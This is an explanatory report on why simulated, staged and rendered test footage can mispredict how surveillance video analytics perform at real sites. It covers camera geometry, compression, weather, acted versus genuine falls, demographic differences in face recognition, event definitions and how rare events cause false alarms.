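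The simulated score can even fall when a model gets better at detecting real climbers. If training on real images stops the model from responding to the jump, c drops to zero. A model with k = 0.80 would score 0.80 in the test, 15 points below the original model, although it detects twice as many real climbers.

Developers usually find the faults of a simulation by testing on real images. When Dergachov and Aizatskyi studied their first model's errors on real drone pictures, they found that their virtual cars were too often white, black, red or blue, while most real cars were grey, dark brown or black. The virtual camera also pointed straight down too often. After the second version, they found that their software drew boxes around only the visible part of a partly hidden car, whereas the boxes in the real dataset covered the whole car. A test on held-out rendered images would have shown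 none of these faults, because those images would have had the same colours, camera angles and boxes.

The best rendered dataset for training may not be the best for testing. Nowruzi and colleagues found that video game images were better for training than Synscapes, a more photorealistic rendered dataset. But detectors trained on real images scored much higher on Synscapes than on the other rendered test sets, which suggests its images were closer to what those detectors had learned. That makes Synscapes the more promising test set of the two, although a high score could also mean its images are easy.

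### Whether image similarity can replace a real test

A developer without labelled real footage might instead measure how closely the simulated images resemble real ones. The standard measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A neural network trained on photographs turns each image into a list of numbers. The tester then computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these lists for the real images (r) and the synthetic ones (s):

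FID = ‖μᵣ − μₛ‖² + trace(Σᵣ + Σₛ − 2(ΣᵣΣₛ)^½).

A lower value means that the two sets are more alike.

Marian, Kang and Buddery (2026), in *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?*, tested whether FID and related measures predict how useful synthetic images will be for training. They used three sets of real images, showing pedestrians, potted plants and traffic signs, and added images from six generators to each set, in seven amounts from 10 to 150 per cent of the real training set. They trained a detector on every mixture and tested it on real images. For detectors trained from scratch, the best mixture raised AP from 0.46 to 0.49 for pedestrians and from 0.16 to 0.21 for potted plants.

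The amount of synthetic data can affect both the similarity measures and the detector's accuracy, so the two could be correlated even if the measures don't indicate which generator is best. Marian and colleagues therefore controlled for the amount of data when computing the correlations. After this adjustment, no measure consistently predicted accuracy across the three image sets and both training methods (from scratch and from weights already trained on photographs).

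They also tried using the measures to choose a generator. For potted plants, with a detector trained from scratch, a relative of FID identified the best generator at all three amounts they checked. For pedestrians, even the most successful measure never identified the best generator, though using its choice lost only 0.003 AP on average. These results overstate how well the measures work, because the team chose the most successful one for each image set after seeing the results. However, they calculated each distance by comparing fewer than 180 images at a time, and random error in such small samples may have hidden a real relationship.

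The study is about training, so it doesn't directly show whether footage with a low FID makes a good test set. FID would be a weak check on test footage because it compares single images and so can't detect faults in movement, such as the jumping feet. It also describes each image as a whole, so it may miss flaws in an intruder at a distant fence, who may take up less than 1 per cent of the picture.

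## Cameras, networks, light and weather

Anyone estimating field performance must first assume that the test images resemble those from the site's cameras. Site images depend on the camera's position and focus, the amount of light, the weather and the network's effect on the video, and a simulation can get any of these wrong.

### Distance and viewing angle

A distant person covers few pixels. If a camera points at someone of height H from a distance d, and hangs at about that person's height, the person's height in pixels is roughly

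p = fH / d, with f = W / (2 tan(θ/2)),

where W is the width of the picture in pixels and θ is the horizontal angle of view. For a camera with a picture 1,920 pixels wide and a 90-degree lens, f is 960. A person 1.7 metres tall is then 163 pixels high at 10 metres and 41 pixels high at 40 metres.

Many detectors shrink the picture before they process it. The one used in *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems* (O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues, 2022) takes images 544 pixels wide, which would reduce a standing person's height to 46 pixels at 10 metres and 12 pixels at 40 metres. Suppose such a detector can detect only people who are at least 20 pixels high. Its limit for a standing person is then 23 metres, so it could find every actor in a test at 10 metres and miss every intruder at 40. If a metre-high wall hides the intruder's legs, the limit falls to about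 10 metres, and for a crawling intruder half a metre high it is about 7.

Mounting the camera higher makes people look shorter. When the camera is on top of a 10-metre pole, a person standing 10 metres from its foot is about 89 pixels high instead of 163, and the image shows mostly their head and shoulders. *Study on influence of the region of interest(ROI)* (Lee and Shin, 2023) reports a different problem in tunnels, where cameras hang so low that incidents more than 100 metres away are almost impossible to detect.

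Camera angle also affects how well models recognise what people are doing. For *Exploring the Impact of Rendering Method and Motion Quality on Model Performance*, Panev, Kim and colleagues filmed 24 people performing 11 everyday actions, such as waving or carrying a shovel, with two cameras on low tripods and one on a drone. A model trained on the tripod footage recognised 83 per cent of actions in new tripod footage but only 51 per cent in drone footage. A model trained on drone footage recognised 79 per cent of actions in drone footage, so the first model's drop came mainly from the lack of drone footage in its training data.

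### Focus, darkness and infrared

Blur from a badly focused lens or a shaking camera smears the outlines that detectors rely on. *COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark for detecting camouflaged objects, found blur and noise much more harmful than changes in brightness or colour.

The effect of motion blur on detection depends on the blur's length relative to the size of the person in the image. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) used software to add bad weather, blur and darkness to two sets of drone images, then tested how well three detectors found people in them. The strongest motion blur lowered recall from nearly 0.9 to between 0.33 and 0.48 on one set and from nearly 0.8 to almost zero on the other. The software scaled the blur to the size of the image, so it was 16 pixels long in the first set and 100 in the second, although most people were about the same size in pixels in both.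 A tester who finds that a product tolerates blur on one camera can't assume it will do so on a camera with a different resolution or lens.

In the dark, a sensor collects less light, so random noise makes up more of the picture. Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated both effects. With a third of the original light, the three detectors found 18 to 42 per cent of the people in the set with smaller pictures. With 4.5 per cent of the light, none of them found anyone in either set. Lowering the alert threshold would not have helped, because average precision, which covers all thresholds, was at most 0.01.

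They also ran one of the detectors on 300 real drone images taken at dusk or night, and it found 2 of 759 people. Darkness may not be the only cause, because the detector was trained on staged rescues in open country and the real images showed city streets. Testing it on daytime images of the same streets would have shown how much the change of scene contributed.

Many security cameras switch to monochrome at night and light the scene with infrared lamps, so a detector can no longer use colour. Blur can also be a problem in infrared images. *WiSE-OD* (2025) tested detectors on infrared images with added distortions. On one test set, the best average precision was 0.47 with defocus blur and 0.63 with JPEG compression. These figures don't measure how much accuracy a product loses when a camera switches from colour to infrared.

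### Compression and missing frames

Moderate compression does little harm to detection accuracy. O'Byrne and colleagues compressed 50 real surveillance videos to five quality levels and ran the same detector on each version. F1 was 0.89 at an average of 2.32 megabits per second and also at 0.34, about a seventh of the data. It fell to 0.84 at 0.19 megabits per second and 0.76 at 0.12.

Scores for individual scenes differed widely from the averages. At the strongest compression, some scenes still scored well, while others, especially dark or unevenly lit ones, scored badly. Compression most affected the detection of small objects. In the lightly compressed video, 90 per cent of the people the detector missed were smaller than 112 pixels in the shrunken picture. In the most compressed video, that threshold was 166 pixels. Distance and compression therefore worsen each other's effects, which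 a test that varies only one of them would not show.

The most relevant experiment for buyers is in *Image usefulness of compressed surveillance footage with different scene contents* (Tsifouti, 2016). Tsifouti took four products that had passed the British government's i-LIDS tests and ran them on 110 staged intrusions from the public i-LIDS footage of a fenced strip. Each product processed the uncompressed video and 12 degraded versions, six at 25 frames per second and six at 5. Tsifouti played every clip ten times because a product sometimes detected an intrusion in one playing and missed it in the next.

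The table gives the share of intrusions detected, calculated from the curves that Tsifouti fitted to the results.

| Product | 25 frames/s, 2,000 kbit/s | 25 frames/s, 200 kbit/s | 5 frames/s, 400 kbit/s | 5 frames/s, 40 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

At 25 frames per second, reducing the data by 90% had no statistically significant effect on any product. At 5 frames per second, compression significantly lowered detection by products A and D. A running person moves farther between frames at the lower rate, which gives a product that tracks movement less information.

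On these figures, A drops from second place with the best video to last with the worst, and C rises from last to first. A buyer with a slow network who relied on a test with clean video could therefore choose the wrong product. But the reversal depends partly on how detections are counted. When Tsifouti counted an intrusion only if a product detected it in all ten playings, A and D did better than B and C at both frame rates.

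Larger figures were not always easier to detect. All four products had trouble with some intruders at 10 metres, the shortest distance in the test, and Tsifouti suspects that the software misclassified them as spiders on the lens. A buyer can therefore use a minimum size in pixels to judge when a person is too small to detect, but can't assume that the system will detect everyone larger.

Compression can also delay an alert without preventing it. Mahendrarajah (2011), in *Investigation of the performance of video analytics systems with compressed video*, found that an approved product took longer to raise an alarm as compression increased. Even a small delay could push an alert past the ten-second limit in the i-LIDS rules.

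Even these tests are less severe than a bad network. Tsifouti's slow versions show each remaining frame for exactly a fifth of a second, whereas a congested link can lose several frames at once and then recover. *On the impurity of street-scene video footage*, by Henderson, Blasi and colleagues, also lists corrupted video among the problems of working with real street footage.

### Rain, glare and shadows

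Simulated rain barely affected detection in one of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's image sets but severely reduced it in the other. One detector's recall fell from 0.89 to 0.86 on the first set and from 0.77 to 0.06 on the second. As with blur, the software had scaled the streaks to the picture, so they were much longer relative to the people in the second set than in the first. Neither result is much use for predicting the effect of real rain at a particular site unless the tester knows how large real streaks look in that site's pictures.

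Glare mainly caused false detections. When the software added sunlight glinting off water, one detector's false detections rose from 33 to 655 across 862 images, and its precision fell from 0.97 to 0.51. Its recall fell less, from 0.88 to 0.63. Puddles that reflect headlights could have a similar effect on a car park camera, and measuring only recall would understate the problem.

A simulation that matches the overall look of bad weather may still not predict how well a detector works in it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast by almost the same amount, but one detector found 39 per cent of people through the smoke and 6 per cent through the dust. The two effects also differed in colour, graininess and how evenly they covered the picture, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

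Shadows were the main cause of false alarms in Tsifouti's test. Most of these came from one 45-minute clip of an ordinary sunny day, in which small clouds kept changing the light and shadows moved through the fence. Product A averaged 21 false alarms per play of one compressed version of this clip. Clips with rain, snow, rabbits or a camera switching between colour and monochrome caused fewer false alarms. A tester who chose only conditions that look difficult to a person might well have left out the sunny clip.

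The makers did not disclose how the four products worked. Software that detects changes against a learned background is likely to be more sensitive to moving shadows than a modern neural detector, so the false alarm counts may not apply to current products.

### A camera knocked out of position

Cameras can move after installation. In road tunnels, workers regularly clean dust off the cameras and often turn them slightly in the process. The detection zone, which the installer drew to cover only the road, then also covers part of the wall.

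Lee and Shin studied two working tunnel cameras that had gradually rotated over five months. To measure the effect of the rotation, they ran the same software on the same footage twice, once with the original zone and once with a zone redrawn to fit the road. The footage contained no incidents, so every alert was false.

| False alerts for stopped vehicles | Original zone | Redrawn zone |
|---|---|---|
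| Camera 1 | 636 | 170 |
| Camera 2 | 984 | 218 |

Redrawing the zone also removed more than 80 per cent of the false pedestrian alerts at each camera. With the original zone, the software mistook reflections and indicator lights on the tunnel wall for vehicles and people because its training images showed only the road.

The detector had an average precision of 0.98 for cars on held-out tunnel images. Those images were all cropped to a correctly drawn zone, so the score could not have shown the effect of the moved cameras. It was also a poor predictor of false alarms when the zone was correct. Even with the redrawn zones, the software raised around 20 false alerts for stopped vehicles per camera per hour, over about nine and a half hours of footage per camera.

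A simulated camera stays where the tester puts it. The tester could easily turn it a few degrees, leave the detection zone unchanged and count the extra alerts. That count would show how often someone needs to check the real cameras.

### Which kinds of realism matter

Simulators handle geometry well. If the tester knows the camera's position and lens, a graphics engine can calculate how large a person looks at 40 metres and whether a wall hides their legs. Compression is easy to reproduce too, because the tester can run rendered video through the encoder the site uses.

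Noise and the camera's own processing are harder to reproduce. Bosch lists shutter, noise reduction, contrast and day/night mode among the camera settings that affect its analytics. A clean rendered frame has had none of this processing. It also compresses more easily than a noisy night picture, so it keeps more detail at the same bitrate. Testers therefore need to add realistic noise before compressing the video.

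Sudhakar, Hanzelka and colleagues, in *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins*, tested which simulation defects matter for training. They photographed household objects on a table and built a simulated copy of the scene, including the lamps. They introduced one defect at a time, trained a detector on each version and tested it on the real photographs.

| Rendered training images | Average precision on real photographs |
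|---|---|
| No added defects | 0.82 |
| Light reduced to 10 per cent | 0.81 |
| Holes in the objects (three levels) | 0.79–0.80 |
| Lighting from a different place | 0.73 |
| Blurred surfaces (two stronger levels) | 0.70–0.71 |
| Roughened shapes (two stronger levels) | 0.66–0.69 |

The overall light level hardly mattered, probably because neural networks adjust for brightness. Yet in Vinaykumar and Kamasani's test, darkness severely reduced performance, even though the light was slightly brighter than here. One likely reason is that they also added sensor noise, though they have not tested noise and dimness separately. A simulator that creates night only by dimming the lights may therefore leave out what harms performance most. Simulated night can also be harder than real night, as it was at the Eindhoven junction.

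Both the images and the movement in simulated video can affect how well a model learns to recognise actions. Panev and colleagues trained models on rendered people and tested them on real video from the low cameras. Accuracy was 77 per cent when a conventional graphics engine produced the images and 71 per cent when a neural network did, compared with 83 per cent for training on real video. With the graphics engine, using movements recorded by motion capture instead of movements estimated from ordinary video raised accuracy from 57 to 66 per cent for the drone camera but made no difference for the low cameras. Realistic movement may therefore matter more for a camera on a tall pole than for one at head height.

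A simulation can be a good test without looking real. If a detector misses the same people and raises the same false alarms on crude renderings as on site footage, the renderings predict its performance at the site. Research on training offers some support for giving appearance less weight. Vanherle, Moonen and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Training Object Detection Models with Synthetic Data*, trained detectors to find metal parts, using either exact rendered copies of real photographs or copies with random lighting. For detectors trained from scratch, random lighting gave much better results on real photographs, even with equal numbers of images.

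But when the detectors had first been trained on a large collection of real photographs, the exact copies became the best rendered training set. If the same holds for testing, a crude simulation could produce the same errors as real footage in one vendor's detector but different errors in another's, depending on how each was trained. A tester would have to compare errors on simulated and real footage for every product.

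Simulated and real results can also stop agreeing when a developer updates a product. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's simulated darkness at first seemed to agree with real night images, since one detector found nobody in the most severe simulated darkness and only 2 of 759 people in the real images. After they trained that detector further on moderately darkened images, its recall in the most severe simulated darkness rose from zero to 0.19, but it found only 4 of the 759 people in the real night images.

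## People, behaviour and what counts as an event

Even a simulation that matched a site's cameras perfectly could give a misleading score. The people in it might behave differently from those at the site, or the tester and the guard might disagree about which alerts are correct.

### Acted events and real ones

An actor who climbs a fence for a test usually starts on cue, climbs where the camera has a clear view and finishes before the clip ends. A real intruder might wait by the fence for ten minutes, try the gate, leave and come back an hour later behind a parked van. It is hard to say when that intrusion began, but rules such as the ten-second limit in the i-LIDS tests require an exact start time. Real sites also have bystanders, who block the camera's view and give the tracker more people to follow. Staged datasets often reuse the same few actors, so a model can learn to rely on their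 appearance instead of their behaviour.

The action clips that Panev and colleagues filmed show people performing set activities in daylight in a field, in a car park or on a tennis court. The team cropped the clips around the performer, so they don't test whether a model can pick the right person out of a crowd.

Falls provide the best evidence on whether acting matters, because researchers have recordings of both acted and real ones. *Analysis of Android Device-Based Solutions for Fall Detection*, a review, describes the usual test, in which one to eight young, healthy adults fall onto a pad. Real falls are faster and jerkier than these acted ones.

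Many fall detectors use a wearable motion sensor instead of a camera. Lighting, lenses and backgrounds can't affect such a sensor, so if it does worse on real falls than on simulated ones, the likely cause is a difference in how people move. In 2012, *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* tested 13 detection methods that had been tried only on simulated falls, where developers often reported detecting every fall. The methods did not perform well on real falls. Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, reach the same conclusion about fall detectors in general, and blame simulations that cover too few of the ways people fall.

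Better scripts for acted falls may help detectors recognise real ones. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* based its laboratory falls on the most common circumstances of older people's real falls. A wearable detector trained on these acted falls detected 8 of 10 real ones, with 0.05 to 0.15 false alarms an hour. Ten falls are too few for a precise figure (the 95 per cent interval for recall runs from 0.49 to 0.94). The detector also used a more advanced method than most earlier ones, so the improvement may not come from the scripts alone.

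Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) compared staged and genuine falls on video in *OmniFall*. They relabelled eight staged datasets under one scheme and collected 818 internet clips of genuine accidents. They then trained a separate copy of one video model on each of seven staged datasets, and tested each copy on held-out clips from its own dataset and on the accidents. Four of the seven copies detected every fall in the staged test, but only 57, 16, 9 and 8 per cent of falls in the accident clips. A perfect score on acted falls therefore gave almost no indication of how many real falls a model would detect.

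Acting is only part of the explanation, because the accident clips also have moving cameras and more varied settings. The copy trained on CMDFall, the largest staged dataset, had an F1 of 0.52 on the accidents and between 0 and 0.80 on the six other staged datasets. Changing the rooms, cameras and actors could therefore lower F1 as much as switching from acted to genuine falls.

Schneider and colleagues also tested models trained differently, including two general-purpose models, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, that they had not trained to detect falls. The table gives F1 scores for falls.

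| Model | Acted falls (CMDFall) | Genuine accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CMDFall | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Trained on eight staged datasets | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Trained on staged and generated footage | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Trained on generated footage | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.65 | 0.68 |

A buyer who chose the model with the highest score on acted falls could easily have picked the one that did worst on genuine accidents. The Spearman correlation between the two columns, calculated from the unrounded scores, is −0.70. This is partly because three of the models had trained on other clips from CMDFall, which gave them an advantage on the acted falls.

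The accident clips are also an imperfect substitute for field footage. They are internet videos of mishaps, not recordings of frail people falling at home, and the team selected clips in which the fall was clearly visible.

The evidence is weaker for fights. *Detection of Fights in Videos* (2022) reports that detectors reach almost 100 per cent accuracy on older collections of fights from ice hockey and films. On two collections from surveillance or mobile cameras, the figures are a mean average precision of 79.5 per cent and an area under the curve of 81.9 per cent, but these can't be compared directly with accuracy. Hockey fights are also real, so the comparison isn't simply between acted and spontaneous violence. They may be easy to detect because the players and rink look similar in every game. *Vision-based Fight Detection from Surveillance Cameras* (2020) points out that the people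 and backgrounds in surveillance footage vary.

### Look-alikes

Many harmless everyday events resemble the ones a system should detect. Friends wrestle, parents grab running children, and electricians lie on the floor to reach a cable. A scriptwriter working from a list of incidents can easily leave these out. If a test contains fights and people walking past each other but no hugs, a system that raises an alert whenever two people touch will get an excellent score.

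Scripts can include activities that look alike, but only those the scriptwriter thought of. Panev and colleagues deliberately chose activities that are easy to confuse, such as waving hello and shaking a fist, or carrying a shovel and carrying a baseball bat.

Staged fall datasets have few examples of people who stay on the floor after a fall, because actors usually get up straight away. A person who can't get up looks much like one who has chosen to lie down, and Schneider and colleagues label the two separately because confusing them would have serious practical consequences. In UP-Fall, one of the staged datasets, the two general-purpose models classified 95 to 97 per cent of fallen people as lying down. A care home relying on such a model would get no alert for most residents who were stuck on the floor.

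Generated footage can supply the missing examples, and Schneider and colleagues included many clips of people who stay down. As a test, however, this footage strongly favoured the model trained on it. That model recognised fallen people better than the one trained on the eight staged datasets in both generated clips and genuine accidents, but the generated clips greatly exaggerated the difference. Its F1 was 34 points higher in generated clips (0.66 against 0.32) and only 3 points higher in genuine accidents (0.42 against 0.39).

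Different models also raise alerts for different events. According to MIT News, researchers at MIT and Penn State University found that large language models could recommend calling the police over home surveillance videos that showed no crime. The same model might flag one vehicle break-in but not a similar one.

### Who appears in the test

A test with few kinds of people can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 95 of the 100 people in a test walk unaided and 5 use wheelchairs. A system that detects 95 per cent of those walking and 40 per cent of those in wheelchairs still has an overall recall of 92 per cent. Overall recall could also hide poor detection of children, people with walking frames and people in long coats.

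Reporting results by group helps only if each group is large enough. If a test includes ten wheelchair users and the system detects all ten, its true recall for wheelchair users could be as low as 74 per cent, because a system with that recall would detect all ten about one time in 20. Filming one wheelchair user ten times would provide less evidence. The eight staged fall datasets have only 101 performers in total, half of them in CMDFall.

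Some of the clearest measurements of group differences come from face recognition. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* describes an official test by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. Essex Police uses the software, from the company Corsight, to check the faces of people who pass a camera against a watchlist. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reports that in the NPL test it correctly identified 89 per cent of people on a watchlist of 18,000, with a false positive rate of 0.017 per cent. University of Cambridge researchers found that it identified just over half of those on the watchlist. Biometric Update gives the threshold for the Cambridge result but not for the NPL's, so different thresholds may explain some of the gap.

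Both studies found differences between groups. Essex Police (2026) reports that the software was better at identifying Black males than any other group, and that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* adds that, in the Cambridge study, the software was more likely to identify men than women. Higher recall normally counts as better performance, but here it makes a Black offender who walks past the camera more likely to be caught than a white one. Comparing only false identifications would not have shown this difference.

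The NPL found that false identifications varied widely by ethnicity in another system, which British police use to search custody photographs for a suspect. A press report in the AI Incident Database gives false positive rates of 0.04 per cent for white subjects, 4 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for Black subjects at a low threshold setting. In a test group that was 90 per cent white, 5 per cent Asian and 5 per cent Black, the average rate would be about 0.5 per cent, less than a tenth of the rate for Black subjects.

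Group differences can also depend on the threshold, so a test at one setting may not show how fair a system is at another. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces complained that a more accurate version of the custody search produced too few potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the biased one. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias only in late November 2025.

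American tests show that the problem extends beyond British systems. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that differences between demographic groups remain in the latest NIST results for software that compares pairs of faces. These figures can't be applied to intrusion or fall detection, which don't depend on recognising a face, but they show that a system with good overall accuracy can perform very differently for different people.

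Testers could use rendered people to check whether a system's detections depend on a person's appearance, because they can change the person's body or clothes and keep the movement the same. Panev and colleagues recorded the movements of 26 people and transferred each person's movements to 16 virtual characters. They used the results mainly for training, but a tester could do the same with a fall or a climb. If a system detected the event with one character but not with another under the same camera and lighting, the cause would have to be the character's appearance.

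This method can't show how different people move. An 80-year-old character animated with a young actor's fall still falls like a young person. For SynADL, a rendered dataset of older people's daily activities that Panev and colleagues describe, its makers instead scanned 15 people and animated the resulting characters with movements recorded from the same 15.

Generated footage can easily add variety. Schneider and colleagues specified six age groups and seven categories of race and ethnicity for their 12,000 clips. But the video model tended to show people smiling as they fell until the team asked for startled or panicked expressions. The team also warns that the generator may not faithfully represent groups with little footage in its training data. If a detector misses more falls by elderly women in generated clips, the fault could lie with the detector or with how the generator draws elderly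 women, and researchers would need real footage of elderly women to tell which.

### When a bag counts as abandoned

A traveller puts a suitcase down in a station and walks four metres to a ticket machine, just outside the camera's view. After 60 seconds, the system raises an alert. Two minutes later, the traveller comes back for the suitcase.

The alert was correct under the view rule, which counts a bag as abandoned once its owner has been out of the picture for 60 seconds, but false under the distance rule, which requires the owner to have been more than ten metres away for 60 seconds. The i-LIDS rule requires the owner to have left "the area", so whether the alert was correct under that rule depends on where the tester draws the area's boundary.

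This choice can change which product scores better in a test. Suppose that, over a week, 14 people leave their bags and go far away, while 10 leave their bags but wait nearby, just out of view. System A uses one camera and raises 20 alerts: 12 for bags whose owners are far away, 6 for bags whose owners are nearby and 2 for shadows. System B also uses the camera above the ticket machine and raises 14 alerts: 12 for bags whose owners are far away, 1 for a bag whose owner is nearby and 1 for a shadow.

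| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, view rule | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| System B, view rule | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| System A, distance rule | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| System B, distance rule | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

System A scores higher under the view rule and System B scores higher under the distance rule, although the footage and each system's alerts are the same under both. System B loses points under the view rule for ignoring nine bags whose owners were only a few steps away.

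A technical false alarm is an alert where the defined event did not happen, such as System A's two alerts for shadows. An operational false alarm fits the definition but is of no use to the operator. System A's six alerts for bags with owners nearby are operational false alarms under the view rule and technical false alarms under the distance rule. The guard makes eight wasted trips under either rule, but a test using the view rule counts only two of the alerts as errors.

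Technical and operational false alarms need different remedies. A developer can reduce technical false alarms by improving the detector so that it no longer mistakes shadows for bags. A better detector won't remove operational false alarms, because the system is already following its rule. The site would have to change the rule, for example by waiting three minutes instead of one before raising an alert, which would also delay alerts for dangerous bags.

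Simulated footage often avoids the difficulty. If an actor drops a bag and walks straight out of the station, both rules count the bag as abandoned, so the test can't show how much the choice of rule matters. In rendered footage, software can apply the distance rule exactly, because a game engine has the owner's position even when the owner is out of view. The labels would then use information that a single-camera system can't have. Neither rule captures whether the owner intends to come back, which is what the guard most wants to know.

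### General models on police body-camera footage

Recent general-purpose AI models can answer questions about video without special training, which makes them attractive for security work. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these models handle real police footage, using publicly available recordings from officers' body cameras. The researchers, from Princeton and the University of Pennsylvania, presented the work at a computer vision conference in September 2026.

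Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* describes a dataset of 185 hours of public video from police in California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, D.C. Thirty-three students labelled clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute, noting whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical aid. The team then tested 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. On one-minute clips, the models' accuracy ranged from 11 per cent to about 77 per cent. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best, had difficulty recognising when an officer had drawn a weapon.

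Olga Russakovsky, who led the research, attributes the errors to training on staged, well-lit, clear video, whereas body-camera footage is grainy, blurry and fast-moving. Her explanation is plausible, but the published figures don't include the same models' scores on staged clips of the same actions, so they don't measure how much accuracy the models lose on real footage. An overall accuracy figure doesn't separate missed handcuffings from false reports of handcuffing. The team did not test the specialised products that police departments already use. Footage from fixed cameras may be easier for the models because it is steadier.

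The named models were also more than a year behind the best available by the end of 2026. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested newer ones on 27 British body-camera recordings totalling 118 minutes. Each system had to list the events in a recording and their times, using 16 categories such as handcuffing or Taser use. An event counted as correct if its category matched the reference and the times overlapped enough. The table also gives the share of reported events that another AI model judged unsupported by the recording.

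| System | F1 | Unsupported events |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own combination of models | 0.63 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 0.52 | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 0.50 | 29.5% |

The four systems ranked in the same order at every recording length, but their scores differed. The best system's F1 was 0.68 on recordings shorter than two minutes and 0.53 on those longer than five. On three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, it was 0.50. A test of short, quiet clips would therefore have overstated how well the systems handle a long or chaotic incident. These comparisons rest on few recordings, mostly from news outlets, and some may have been in the models' training data.

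Mustafa and Husain describe the ground truth for such events as "partly contestable". To check the AI judge, two people reviewed 100 of the reported events against the recordings. They found 75 supported, 15 unsupported, 5 partly supported and 5 uncertain. The researchers counted the last two groups as unsupported, which gives an error rate of 25 per cent in this sample. Counting only the clearly unsupported events would give 15 per cent.

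## Rare events, thresholds and the number of false alarms

A test score can mislead even if the images, the people and the definition of the event all match the site, because events are much rarer at a working site than in a test.

### How rarity lowers precision

Cut a camera's video into one-minute clips. Let π be the prevalence (the share of clips that contain an event), R the recall, and φ the false positive rate, meaning the share of uneventful clips that trigger an alert. Out of N clips, Nπ contain an event and produce RNπ correct alerts. The other N(1 − π) clips produce φN(1 − π) false ones. Precision is the correct alerts divided by all alerts, and N cancels out:

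P = Rπ / (Rπ + φ(1 − π)).

The table compares how a detector with a recall of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent performs on a test set in which half the clips contain an event and at a site where one clip in 10,000 does. If each clip lasts one minute, the site has about one event per week of footage.

| | Test set | One camera for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with an event | 5,000 | 1 |
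| Clips without an event | 5,000 | 9,999 |
| Correct alerts | 4,750 | 0.95 |
| False alerts | 50 | 100 |
| Precision | 99% | 0.9% |

The detector performs equally well in both columns, and its precision is much lower at the site only because it has many more chances to raise a false alarm there.

With 200 such cameras, the control room gets about 20,000 false alarms a week, or one every 30 seconds. If an operator needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them occupies one person day and night, which means employing at least four people. The week's alerts also include 190 real events. If the site had only one event a year across all 200 cameras, there would be over a million false alarms for that one event.

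If each camera sees one event per week, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095 per cent, or roughly one false alarm per camera per week, for half the alerts to be correct. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would require about three weeks of uneventful footage without a false alarm. An i-LIDS dataset contains only 24 hours of footage.

The false positive rate also depends on how long the tester makes each clip. A system that raises 0.6 false alarms an hour has a rate of 1 per cent on one-minute clips but about 0.17 per cent on ten-second clips. A buyer should therefore ask for false alarms per camera per day, which don't depend on clip length.

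### Correcting for prevalence

If a test report gives recall and the false positive rate, a buyer can put the site's prevalence into the formula above. If it gives only precision, the buyer also needs to know what share of the test clips contained events. Writing the subscript t for the test and s for the site, the correction is

Pₛ / (1 − Pₛ) = Pₜ / (1 − Pₜ) × [πₛ / (1 − πₛ)] / [πₜ / (1 − πₜ)].

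In the example, the odds that an alert is correct are 95 to 1 in the test. Multiplying those odds by 1/9,999 gives odds of about 1 to 105 at the site.

The correction works only if recall and the false positive rate are the same in simulation and deployment, so it can't fix errors caused by unrealistic images or scripted behaviour. It also can't account for harmless events that the test left out, such as cloud shadows moving across a fence.

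A small test also leaves the false alarm rate uncertain. If the 1 per cent rate comes from 5 false alarms in 500 uneventful clips, its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.3 to 2.3 per cent, or 33 to 234 false alarms per camera per week at the site. A detector that raised no false alarms in those 500 clips would have perfect precision in the test, but its true rate could still be 0.6 per cent, or 60 false alarms per camera per week.

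### What the threshold does

An installer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the system then misses more events. To estimate how much recall falls, suppose that the detector gives every clip a confidence score, and that the scores of clips with events follow one bell curve and those of clips without events follow another of equal width. The table starts with the detector from the example and shows the effect of raising its threshold in steps.

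| False positive rate | False alarms per camera per week | Recall | Precision at the site | F1, half events | F1 at the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.95 | 0.9% | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.81 | 7.5% | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.60 | 37% | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.38 | 79% | 0.56 | 0.52 |

A tester who picks the threshold with the highest F1 on the balanced test set would choose the first row. At the site's prevalence, that row has the lowest F1 and the last row has the highest. Neither row is necessarily the right choice, because F1 doesn't account for how serious a missed intruder or a wasted trip is for the site.

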